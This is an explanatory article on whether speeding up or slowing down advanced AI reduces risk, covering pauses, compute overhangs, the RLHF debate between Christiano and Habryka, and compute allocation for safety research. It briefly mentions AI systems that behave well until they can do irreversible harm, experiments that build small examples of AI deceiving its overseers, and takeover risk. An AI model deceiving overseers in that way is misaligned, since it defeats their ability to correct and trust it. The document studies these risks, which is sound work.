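# Speeding up or slowing down advanced AI as a way to reduce risk

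## What it means to change an AI timeline

Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is the time until AI of some stated capability exists, usually expressed as a date with a probability, such as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Some researchers, companies, campaigners and governments try to change that date because they think the timing of advanced AI, or the speed of progress around its arrival, affects how dangerous it will be. Some want to delay it so that safety research has more time. Others want it sooner because they believe an early start is safer, or because they believe that during a delay people will die each year whom advanced AI could have saved.

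Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in almost every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. They remarked that people had argued more about which is more likely than about which is better. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

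### Forecasting, preparing and changing

A new forecast does not by itself change when AGI will arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cited forecasters on the website Metaculus who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reported that by February 2025 the site's median forecast for a first general AI system was mid-2030. The wording of the two questions may differ. Even if it doesn't, the gap of about eleven years measures a change in what forecasters believed, and does not mean that anybody had brought AGI forward by that much.

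MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on preparation. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they list work to do beforehand, such as drafting rules for property in space and for the rights of digital beings, or building AI tools that help officials make decisions. None of this work requires changing when advanced AI arrives. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

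People confuse preparing for a timeline with changing it because both start from a comparison of dates. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares three worlds, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, to find where a given person's work would have the most effect. It treats the expected value of the future as $p \times V$, where $p$ is the probability that humanity avoids a takeover by AI and $V$ is how good the future will be if it does. Raising $p$ by a small amount $\Delta p$ therefore adds $\Delta p \times V$, so the same reduction in risk is worth more in a world where $V$ is high.

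The two authors estimate $V$ by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes control of the world's resources, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values hold power, and that society then reflects and bargains well. One author gets 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other gets 0.044 and 0.068. On these estimates, a safety researcher should concentrate on the 2027 world only if she can cut takeover risk there by 29% to 54% more than she could in the 2035 world. The authors find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately could do this, but they doubt that funders could. One author calls several of her inputs illegible guesses, and both admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

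In its note, Forethought advises some researchers to work as if AI will arrive in 2027, though it thinks a takeover is probably more likely on that timeline than on later ones. This advice is not an argument that AI should arrive that soon.

The higher value for 2035 is also not by itself a case for delay. One reason to expect a slower takeoff on longer timelines is that, if each improvement is hard to find, AI arrives late and then also improves slowly. A law that delays AI doesn't make improvements harder to find. The remaining research could be as easy as before and the takeoff as fast, or faster if an overhang of unused compute and methods has built up during the delay.

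### Three meanings of "slower"

"Slowing AI down" can mean a later arrival, a longer takeoff, or more months at a particular level of capability. Suppose that, without intervention, AI becomes good enough to help substantially with safety research in January 2029, matches the best human researchers in January 2030, and is far beyond them in January 2031. These invented dates illustrate how differently three measures would work.

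| Measure | AI matches the best researchers | Time spent as a useful safety assistant before that | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2030 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Six-month pause in 2027 | July 2030 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half speed during 2029 and 2030 | January 2031 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half speed from January 2030 | January 2030 | 12 months | 24 months |

The early pause moves every date by six months and leaves the intervals unchanged. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack author felipecalerof criticizes short pauses for this, because they shift the capability curve to the right instead of stretching it. He prefers a limit on compute that rises gradually, so that the world passes slowly through what he calls the critical window, the range of capabilities at which preparation achieves the most.

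Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* gives several good reasons to value late months above early ones: stronger models help with safety research, researchers have a better idea of what the dangerous systems will look like, and governments are more likely to be paying attention. A company also can't spend time and money making a particular model safe until that model exists. But felipecalerof points out that extra months in the window also give thieves longer to steal a model and other groups longer to catch up, so the world could end up worse off if no useful work gets done in that time.

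Researchers disagree about whether a later arrival tends to bring a longer takeoff. Forethought thinks it does. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely with an early arrival, and prefers an early arrival for that reason. The paper accepts that a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be safest of all, since it would give more time before takeoff and just as much during it.

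### The levers

Two inputs account for much of AI progress. In figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse gathered in early 2025, the compute in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. People who want to change a timeline can act on either input, or on the decisions behind them:

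- Governments and suppliers can restrict or expand the supply of compute, and Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees real leverage there because frontier AI depends on a very specific supply chain.
- Companies choose how to divide their compute between training, experiments, safety work and paying customers, and the final training run takes only about a tenth of what they spend on research and development, by felipecalerof's figure.
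- Researchers can publish their methods or keep them secret, and secrecy mostly slows the companies that are behind.
- Investors determine how many chips and engineers a company can pay for, so anything that lowers the expected return, such as a tax on research compute, slows the company down.
- Law can license, cap or forbid certain kinds of development, within one country or by treaty between several.
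- Expectations matter because a government that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too, even if both would have preferred to go slowly together.

These levers differ in how evenly they affect companies. Stein-Perlman notes that a temporary ban on training runs above a certain size stops the leader and lets the others catch up, whereas more expensive compute slows everyone about equally. This difference matters because a company's lead (the time a rival would need to match its current capability) is also the time it can spend on safety without falling behind.

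### State risk and transition risk

Whether delay makes the world safer depends on the kind of risk. A state risk accumulates with time spent in a given condition. For example, each month a family lives in a house with faulty wiring adds some chance of fire. A transition risk, which some papers call a step risk, comes from making a change. If the family has the house rewired, the electrician may make a mistake, whether the work is done this year or next. Waiting reduces this risk only if the family uses the time to find a better electrician, and the old wiring could still start a fire in the meantime.

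The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risks and transition (or "step") risks, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Asteroids are a typical state risk, and the creation of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest transition risk.

McAleese uses the pair to set out the basic trade-off. Delay lowers the transition risk from superintelligence by giving alignment researchers more time, but it also prolongs humanity's exposure to everything else that could cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or some comparably permanent ruin). He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He takes his estimates of the other risks from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*,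 which gives about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together and about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. These add up to roughly 0.003% a year, so on these numbers a year of delay removes about three hundred times as much risk as it adds.

The margin is much thinner once McAleese includes other new technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and the remaining man-made dangers add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1 percentage points a year. The even spread is unreliable, though, because these dangers come with particular inventions, and an aligned superintelligence that existed first might help people survive them. McAleese concludes that another year of delay might well reduce total risk, but hundreds of years probably would not.

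He says his starting figures are guesses and argues that it is enough to get them within a factor of ten. That accuracy seems to be enough for the comparison with asteroids and nuclear war, but it is not enough for the comparison with engineered pandemics, because a gain ten times smaller would leave the two sides about level.

The weakest assumption is that risk falls in a straight line. McAleese expected diminishing returns because researchers solve the easy problems first, but he supposed that growth in the number of researchers, and in the relevance of their work as AI neared its final form, would cancel them out. A reviewer of the project objected that cutting the risk from 2% to 1% would probably take longer than cutting it from 50% to 49%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese acknowledged that he might have underestimated the problem.

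If each year of waiting reduces risk by the same amount, a delay that is worth starting is worth continuing for the full fifty years. If each year instead removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk, the first year still removes one percentage point, but a year that begins with risk at 10% removes only 0.2 points. A year that begins at 2% removes 0.04 points, which is less than other technologies add. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile after some date, which Bostrom (2026) has since tried to calculate.

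The same reviewer questioned the assumption that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate all other existential risks. If it would only reduce them, a year without it adds less risk than the assumption implies, which favours delay.

Ord's figures may also be too low for the years just before superintelligence. Forethought suggests that early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has built the defences, and that great powers may be especially prone to fight during this period. One Forethought author puts the chance of a catastrophe other than a takeover or a seizure of power at 3% if AI automates its own research by 2027 and 4% if this happens by 2035. The other puts it at 1.5% and 3%. On these estimates, each year of delay adds between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points of risk. That is around forty to sixty times McAleese's total for state risk, though the comparison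 is loose because the Forethought estimates include some disasters short of extinction. The added risk is still well below a gain of one point a year, but it is at least as large as the gains that remain once the easy research is done.

### The order in which technologies arrive

So far the question has been how long to wait for one technology. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asked in what order several should arrive. He thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and for something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. (He may have been too pessimistic. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some promising kinds of nuclear technology, largely without a formal ban.) But he argued that people can influence the rate at which different technologies develop, and perhaps their sequence.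 He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this means getting vaccines, sensors and protective gear before new weapons.

On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of progress. *Differential technological development*, a summary of writings on the idea, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if the world of 1800 were replaced with that of 1900, the same things would happen in the long run, only a hundred years sooner. Speed still matters somewhat, because faster progress would also shorten the wait between a new weapon and the defence against it, but it would not make the defence arrive first.

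When Bostrom applied the principle to AI in 2002, he wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could help defend against hazardous nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. By his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he still held the principle but had come to regard fast progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable. A big reason for the change, according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, was that he now judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI itself.

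The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, now uses the idea to decide what governments should fund. Its *Preparing for Launch* warns that dangerous AI capabilities will spread quickly while too few projects use AI to build technologies that favour defence. Applied to AI development itself, the principle is to speed up safety research relative to capabilities. This is possible only to the extent that safety research does not also make AI more capable.

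## Training on human feedback, and whether safety research speeds AI up

Safety research has a capability side effect when it also speeds up AI progress. Researchers have argued at length about one case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

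### How the method works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and the system adjusts so as to score higher. An Atari game comes with a score, but it is hard to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people to compare examples. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and three processes ran side by side:

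1. The system acted, and the software cut clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person watched the clips in pairs and picked the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward model learned to score clips so as to predict these choices, and the system trained to earn high scores from it.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

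$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

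The reward model makes the method practical. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, but people had to judge less than 1% of it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next word of a text. About 40 hired contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings how to score answers. Finally, the language model answered more prompts and was trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model.

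The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. Training the full-size InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective at that point than training larger ones. That is good news for anyone who wants companies to pay for alignment, but an alignment technique had also made the product much more attractive.

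OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slightly different data. The trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished its initial training in early 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

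That same month, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had never expected RLHF to be enough, because people misjudge the consequences of actions and an AI system might behave well until it can do irreversible harm. But more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also require learning from expensive human judgements, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. He wanted to show that RLHF, the simple version, worked so that people would start on the harder problems.

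He thought the side effect on timelines was small. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He also thought holding it back would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and spending would then grow faster from a lower base. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

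Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He doubted that somebody else would soon have done the work, because the only other company with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, whose staff included many of the same people. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, released when the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come.

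In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka settled part of their disagreement by comparing the extra investment with total AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by large companies. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano was happy to accept. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's guess was eight to sixteen weeks. He thought this money went more directly into AGI than most AI spending did, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

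Habryka's and Christiano's final estimates of ChatGPT's impact differ by a factor of four to eight. They disagree more about RLHF itself, because Habryka credited it with at least half of that impact, while Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have done about as well.

The overhang argument has a weakness too. Christiano assumed that if less money was invested in one year, investment would grow faster later. But the boom led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in designing and making chips, so without it, there might have been fewer chips for AI developers to use in catching up.

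### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

How well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF is an open question. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost by skipping RLHF.

The commenters also discussed commercial models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, and average scores on ordinary tasks don't show how a chatbot responds to users trying to make it misbehave, which a company needs to know before releasing one under its name.

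Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a test in February 2023 of whether imitation training could replace RLHF. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took it as evidence that imitation was no substitute. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence as long as the claim about its training is a guess.

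Researchers could test Christiano's claim about the product directly by giving similar groups of users one of two free chatbots. Both would have the same underlying model and interface, but one would be trained only by imitation and the other also on human feedback. If people used both about equally and neither caused many more scandals, Christiano would be right about the product.

It is unclear how much ChatGPT affected investment in AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, and if investors respond mainly to what the best models can do, most of the money would have come then anyway. But if ChatGPT pushed Google and Microsoft into a race that GPT-4 alone would not have started, its effect lasted much longer. The best evidence would be the two companies' budgets and product plans from shortly before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, especially if they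 showed whether Google was already preparing a comparable chatbot.

### A break-even test

Even a confirmed speed-up doesn't show that the research did harm on balance. The research breaks even when the risk it removes equals the risk that the lost time would have removed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is $r$ percent, each year of delay cuts it by a fraction $k$, and a project removes $b$ percentage points. The project then breaks even if it brings AI forward by

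$$m = \frac{12\,b}{r \times k} \text{ months.}$$

If the risk is 20% and each year of delay cuts it by a tenth, a year of delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and a month lowers it by about 0.17. A safety project that lowers the risk by 0.5 points therefore has no net effect if it also brings AI forward by three months. It is clearly worth doing if it brings AI forward by only one month, but it raises the overall risk if it does so by six.

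The answer changes a lot when delay is worth less. The last two rows below subtract 0.2 points per year of delay for other dangers that accumulate in the meantime. This figure is the upper end of what Forethought's estimates imply.

| Effect of a year's delay on a 20% risk | Net value of a year | Break-even for a project that removes 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a tenth | 2 points | 3 months |
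| Cuts it by a fiftieth | 0.4 points | 15 months |
| Cuts it by a fiftieth, adds 0.2 points of other risk | 0.2 points | 30 months |
| Cuts it by a hundredth, adds 0.2 points of other risk | 0 | Any speed-up is acceptable |

On the first row's assumptions, Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT sped AI up by one to four weeks implies 0.04 to 0.15 points of added risk, and Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks implies 0.3 to 0.6. Even if RLHF were responsible for all of that speed-up, removing a little over half a point of risk would have been enough to offset it on Habryka's figures. Neither man estimated RLHF's benefit in points of risk. Somebody who believes that RLHF only hides bad behaviour, and so gives companies false confidence, would put the benefit at zero or below, in which case any speed-up would make RLHF harmful overall. The disagreement about whether RLHF reduces risk probably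 matters more than the one about how many weeks ChatGPT sped AI up.

The benefits and harms of the work on RLHF should also be compared with the same baseline, which is what would have happened without it. A commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was at best neutral. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. But anyone who credits him with a year of earlier safety research should also count the harm from a year of earlier commercial use.

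The value of a month also depends on when it falls. Christiano pointed out that very little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018, so losing one such week does little harm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a scenario where a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Each month of that pause reduces the risk by almost 3 percentage points on average, so a project that reduces it by 0.5 points but loses a month does far more harm than good. The project breaks even if it loses about five days. In a milder scenario, where the pause cuts the risk from 25% to 10%, it breaks even at twelve days.

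The test also leaves out who builds advanced AI. Habryka worried about more companies competing to build it, as well as about it arriving sooner, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI companies and expected regulation to be harder once both had committed to building it.

### Founding a safety-minded company

Christiano thought the stronger charge against the safety community was that its members had helped to train large language models at all. There is some history behind this. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, led a safety team there that worked on scaling up language models. Anthropic's founders later recalled that the team wanted to forecast AI trends so that others would take it, and safety, seriously. (The basic ingredients came from elsewhere, though. Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment invented the transformer, the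 design on which these models rest.)

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the company said it builds frontier models because some dangers appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on them, so researchers need such models to study either. It also hoped to influence what other companies and governments do. It acknowledged that this might speed up dangerous technology, and said it had kept its first Claude model for research in 2022 instead of releasing it straight away.

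Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. One argued in 2023 that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT and then with a plainer GPT-4, instead of having to respond to each new feature, such as Claude's ability to read very long documents. This critic's admittedly vague guess was that Anthropic had brought AI forward by three to five months over about nine months. If each month of speedup adds 0.17 points of risk, Anthropic would have had to remove 0.5 to 0.8 points in the same period to break even.

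A single research project speeds AI up once, but a company that keeps competing speeds it up by a growing amount. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, reaching $5.56 billion, according to the company accounts that Gan cites. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If the safety research needs a frontier company around it, the test must also count the speed-up caused by the other 94% against it.

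A fair assessment compares Anthropic's effect with what its founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, much of their work would have advanced OpenAI's models, so only the extra speed from adding a rival counts against them. The benefits include any safety results that OpenAI would not have produced, any good practices that rivals copied, and the releases that Anthropic says it delayed until its safety measures had caught up. Nobody seems to have credibly estimated these benefits, and the figure of three to five months is one person's guess.

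### Where the compute for safety should come from

A company that already exists can shift compute towards safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company that divides its compute between capability research (50% at the start), customers (45%) and safety research (5%). Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, starting from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. At each moment the hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is

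$$\lambda = (h + k\dot{F})\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $h$ is the state risk at the current level of capability, $\dot{F}$ is the speed at which capability grows, $k$ is the transition risk per unit of capability gained, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress adds state risk but leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each dangerous step.

A regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe, but it may reduce the value of the services customers receive during takeoff by at most 11.5% and delay any capability by at most 12 months. If it raises safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8% by taking compute from customer services, the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If it puts more than a third of the compute into safety at first and then tapers off, the risk falls to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. In the milder scenario,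 the same approach cuts the risk from 25% to 14%. AI still reaches every capability on its original date, because all the extra safety compute comes from customer services. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

That last finding reverses, and slowing research becomes the better source of compute, if the freed chips would be of little use to customers after takeoff or if research initially takes more than about 64% of the compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that a company like this should slow its capability work before it rations customers further, although the 73% includes free users and internal use as well as research.

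The result also depends on how much safety research achieves. If it is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research reduces risk less than taking it from customers does, because the longer exposure outweighs the extra learning. If nobody learns anything, moving compute from capability research to safety raises the risk. The risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which put the risk at 40% under a regime that requires companies to make a case for safety. Gan chose to treat that regime as a 12-month pause, which makes safety research look very productive.

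### Telling safety research from capability research

Gan then considers a regulator that must fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research does not advance capability, not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the standard budget. When safety research may also advance capability, not knowing adds as much as 5.9 points. Learning in advance whether it does would remove that added risk, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

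In this model, if safety work also advances capabilities, diverting compute to it causes less delay and harms customers less, so the regulator can divert more. But Gan assumes one company and a fixed supply of compute, so the model can't capture Habryka's complaint that RLHF attracted new money and new competitors.

Outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell whether a training run serves safety. Anthropic's 6% figure comes from staff's best-effort labels for a single week, and the company plans its compute as one pool instead of by individual workload. The AI Futures Project, which wants companies to reserve a share of compute for published safety research, accepts that legitimate safety work can advance capability. This evidence suggests that companies do not yet keep the records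 an auditor would need.

Even with better records, it would be hard to classify research as safety or capabilities work. RLHF was alignment research in 2017 and, with the same basic steps, a way to make a better product by 2022. Christiano proposed judging research by the failure it addresses. He favoured work on tasks where people can't tell whether an answer is right, and work that deliberately creates small-scale examples of AI systems deceiving their overseers. A commenter objected that a system that realistically demonstrated such deception would need many of the same abilities as a dangerous one, so building it could advance capabilities.

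## OpenAI's 2023 argument that starting early is safer

Christiano regarded faster AI progress as a small downside of his research. In February 2023, a month after Christiano published his defence of that research, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that an early start could itself make AI safer. Altman considered four combinations, in which AGI could arrive soon or far in the future and the takeoff that followed could be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four.

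### The premises

Altman preferred that AGI arrive early because he thought this made a slow takeoff more likely. One reason was a smaller compute overhang. If AGI first appears after chips have piled up for years, its developers can quickly train a much larger system or run far more copies. When compute is scarce, they will already be using most of the chips they can get, so they can improve the system only about as fast as new chips arrive.

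His other reason was that companies would find it easier to coordinate. In 2023 only a handful of them could train frontier models, and most were Western and said they took AI risk seriously. Training also needed so much compute that, as Altman noted, the world would know who was working on AGI. More companies would probably catch up later, some of them in China, and cheaper chips could make a project easier to hide.

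A slow takeoff would also give people time to learn from each system before the next one. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful models so that the public and governments could see what the models did, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still low. It argued that planning without this experience was difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. When it started, OpenAI itself didn't expect larger models to matter as much as they did, and it later had to change its nonprofit structure to raise enough money to build them. It also said that it had done its best safety work with its most capable models.

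Gradual release doesn't require advanced AI to arrive early, since a company could release small improvements on a slow schedule. The case for starting early also requires that a month during takeoff be worth more than a month before it, for the reasons Stein-Perlman gave.

Altman expected AI that could speed up its own development to improve quickly towards the end, and thought companies would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. He also suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grew.

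### How an overhang forms

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a study by a research group that looks at the history of technology for clues about AI, sets out the mechanism that worries opponents of a pause:

1. A rule stops companies from training more capable models, but chipmakers keep making more and better chips.
2. When the rule ends, companies can train with much more compute than anyone has used before.
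3. Capabilities rise very quickly until the companies have used up the surplus.
4. Progress then returns to the path it would have followed without the pause.

A hypothetical example can help compare the dates. In it, the largest training run in January 2027 uses one unit of compute, and this amount normally doubles every six months. AI becomes a useful research assistant at 2 units and matches the best human researchers at 8. A pause lasts all of 2027, and companies then take six months to put the surplus chips to use.

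| Case | Compute available in January 2028 | AI becomes a useful assistant | AI matches the best researchers | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 units | July 2027 | July 2028 | 12 months |
| Pause, chip supply grows fourfold | 4 units | March 2028 | July 2028 | 4 months |
| Pause, chip supply only doubles | 2 units | April 2028 | January 2029 | 9 months |
| Pause, chip supply stays the same | 1 unit | July 2028 | July 2029 | 12 months |

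If chip supply quadruples during the pause, the largest training run grows from 1 unit of compute to 8 in the first half of 2028, so the compute in use doubles every two months instead of every six. AI still matches the best researchers on the same date as it would have without a pause, but safety researchers have had useful assistants for only four months instead of twelve, because the other eight months now fall before AI can help them.

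The pause works much better if chip investment falls. Suppose investors see that nobody is allowed to train larger models, so chip supply only doubles that year. Growth after the pause is still faster than normal, with a doubling every three months until July 2028, but AI matches the best researchers six months later than it would have without the pause. Safety researchers gain nine months before AI becomes useful and lose three months afterwards, which is a good trade unless a later month is worth more than three earlier ones.

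AI Impacts thinks a pause would probably slow chip progress, because AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, the chips Google designs for it. How much progress slowed would depend on how long investors expected the pause to last. A chipmaker that was sure the pause would end after a year might keep building factories, since they take years to finish.

The timing of the pause also matters. If AI became a useful assistant only at 32 units, companies would have used up the surplus long before then. With chip supply growing fourfold, the pause would not delay that assistant or shorten the time people had to work with it.

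### Chips, methods and ways of using a model

Algorithms can also improve during a pause, because a ban on large training runs leaves researchers free to look for better ones using small runs. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year during the pause in the example, four times as many chips would be equivalent to twelve times as many with the old algorithms. Better algorithms would also weaken any limit on the size of training runs, because a run just under the limit would produce a more capable model each year. However, algorithmic progress might slow during a pause if researchers need large runs to find out which ideas work at scale.

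An overhang can also consist of things existing models can do but nobody has yet got them to do. ChatGPT is a partial example, since further training and a simple chat interface made an existing model much more useful. A pause in training wouldn't necessarily increase this kind of overhang, because developers could spend the time finding better uses for existing models. Keeping models secret probably would increase it, since fewer people could experiment with them. This seems to be the best argument for gradual release, and it applies whether AGI arrives early or late.

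People also mean different things by a compute overhang. One commenter on Altman's essay objected that companies in 2023 could still have spent far more on compute. If somebody had found a way to build transformative AI that year, there would have been a lot of room to scale it up suddenly, so the commenter thought very short timelines implied a large overhang. Another replied that Altman probably meant the growth of computing power over time. If everybody stopped working on AGI for ten years, it might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first commenter was counting the compute companies could already buy, while the second was counting what later chips could do. Building AGI early reduces the second kind of overhang but may increase the first.

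Some overhang would exist even without a pause. Training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so a company that finishes training an AGI will already have enough chips to run many copies.

### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts looked for cases where an outside event stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. It found no good example in several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of its own.

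The closest example was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but these became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. Significant progress resumed in 1963, when a jet-powered car set the record for the first time, and speeds rose very rapidly for two years. They did not quite return to the earlier trend before progress paused again. Optical cables did catch up with their trend after a pause, but that pause came from the technology itself, because the next design needed three simultaneous changes to work.

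The study suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources), and strict guidelines replaced it the next year. The rules are still stricter than before the halt. A ban also discourages investors, and skilled people move to other fields and may not come back.

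A reader raised a serious objection at AI Impacts: most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Racing cars also depended heavily on one input, the engine, and they are the one case in which something like an overhang appeared. But hardly anybody spent much money on land speed records, so racing cars are also weak evidence that AI would have an overhang. The search is good evidence against assuming that progress will always catch up, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that depends on compute as much as AI does.

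Computer chess allows a more precise measurement. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a researcher who posts as hippke, examines how small a computer could have matched Kasparov with better software. He had Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, play 10,000 games against older programs and against versions of itself that could examine fewer positions, to imitate slower computers. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating with the computing power of an ordinary 1994 PC. In hippke's estimate, the better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

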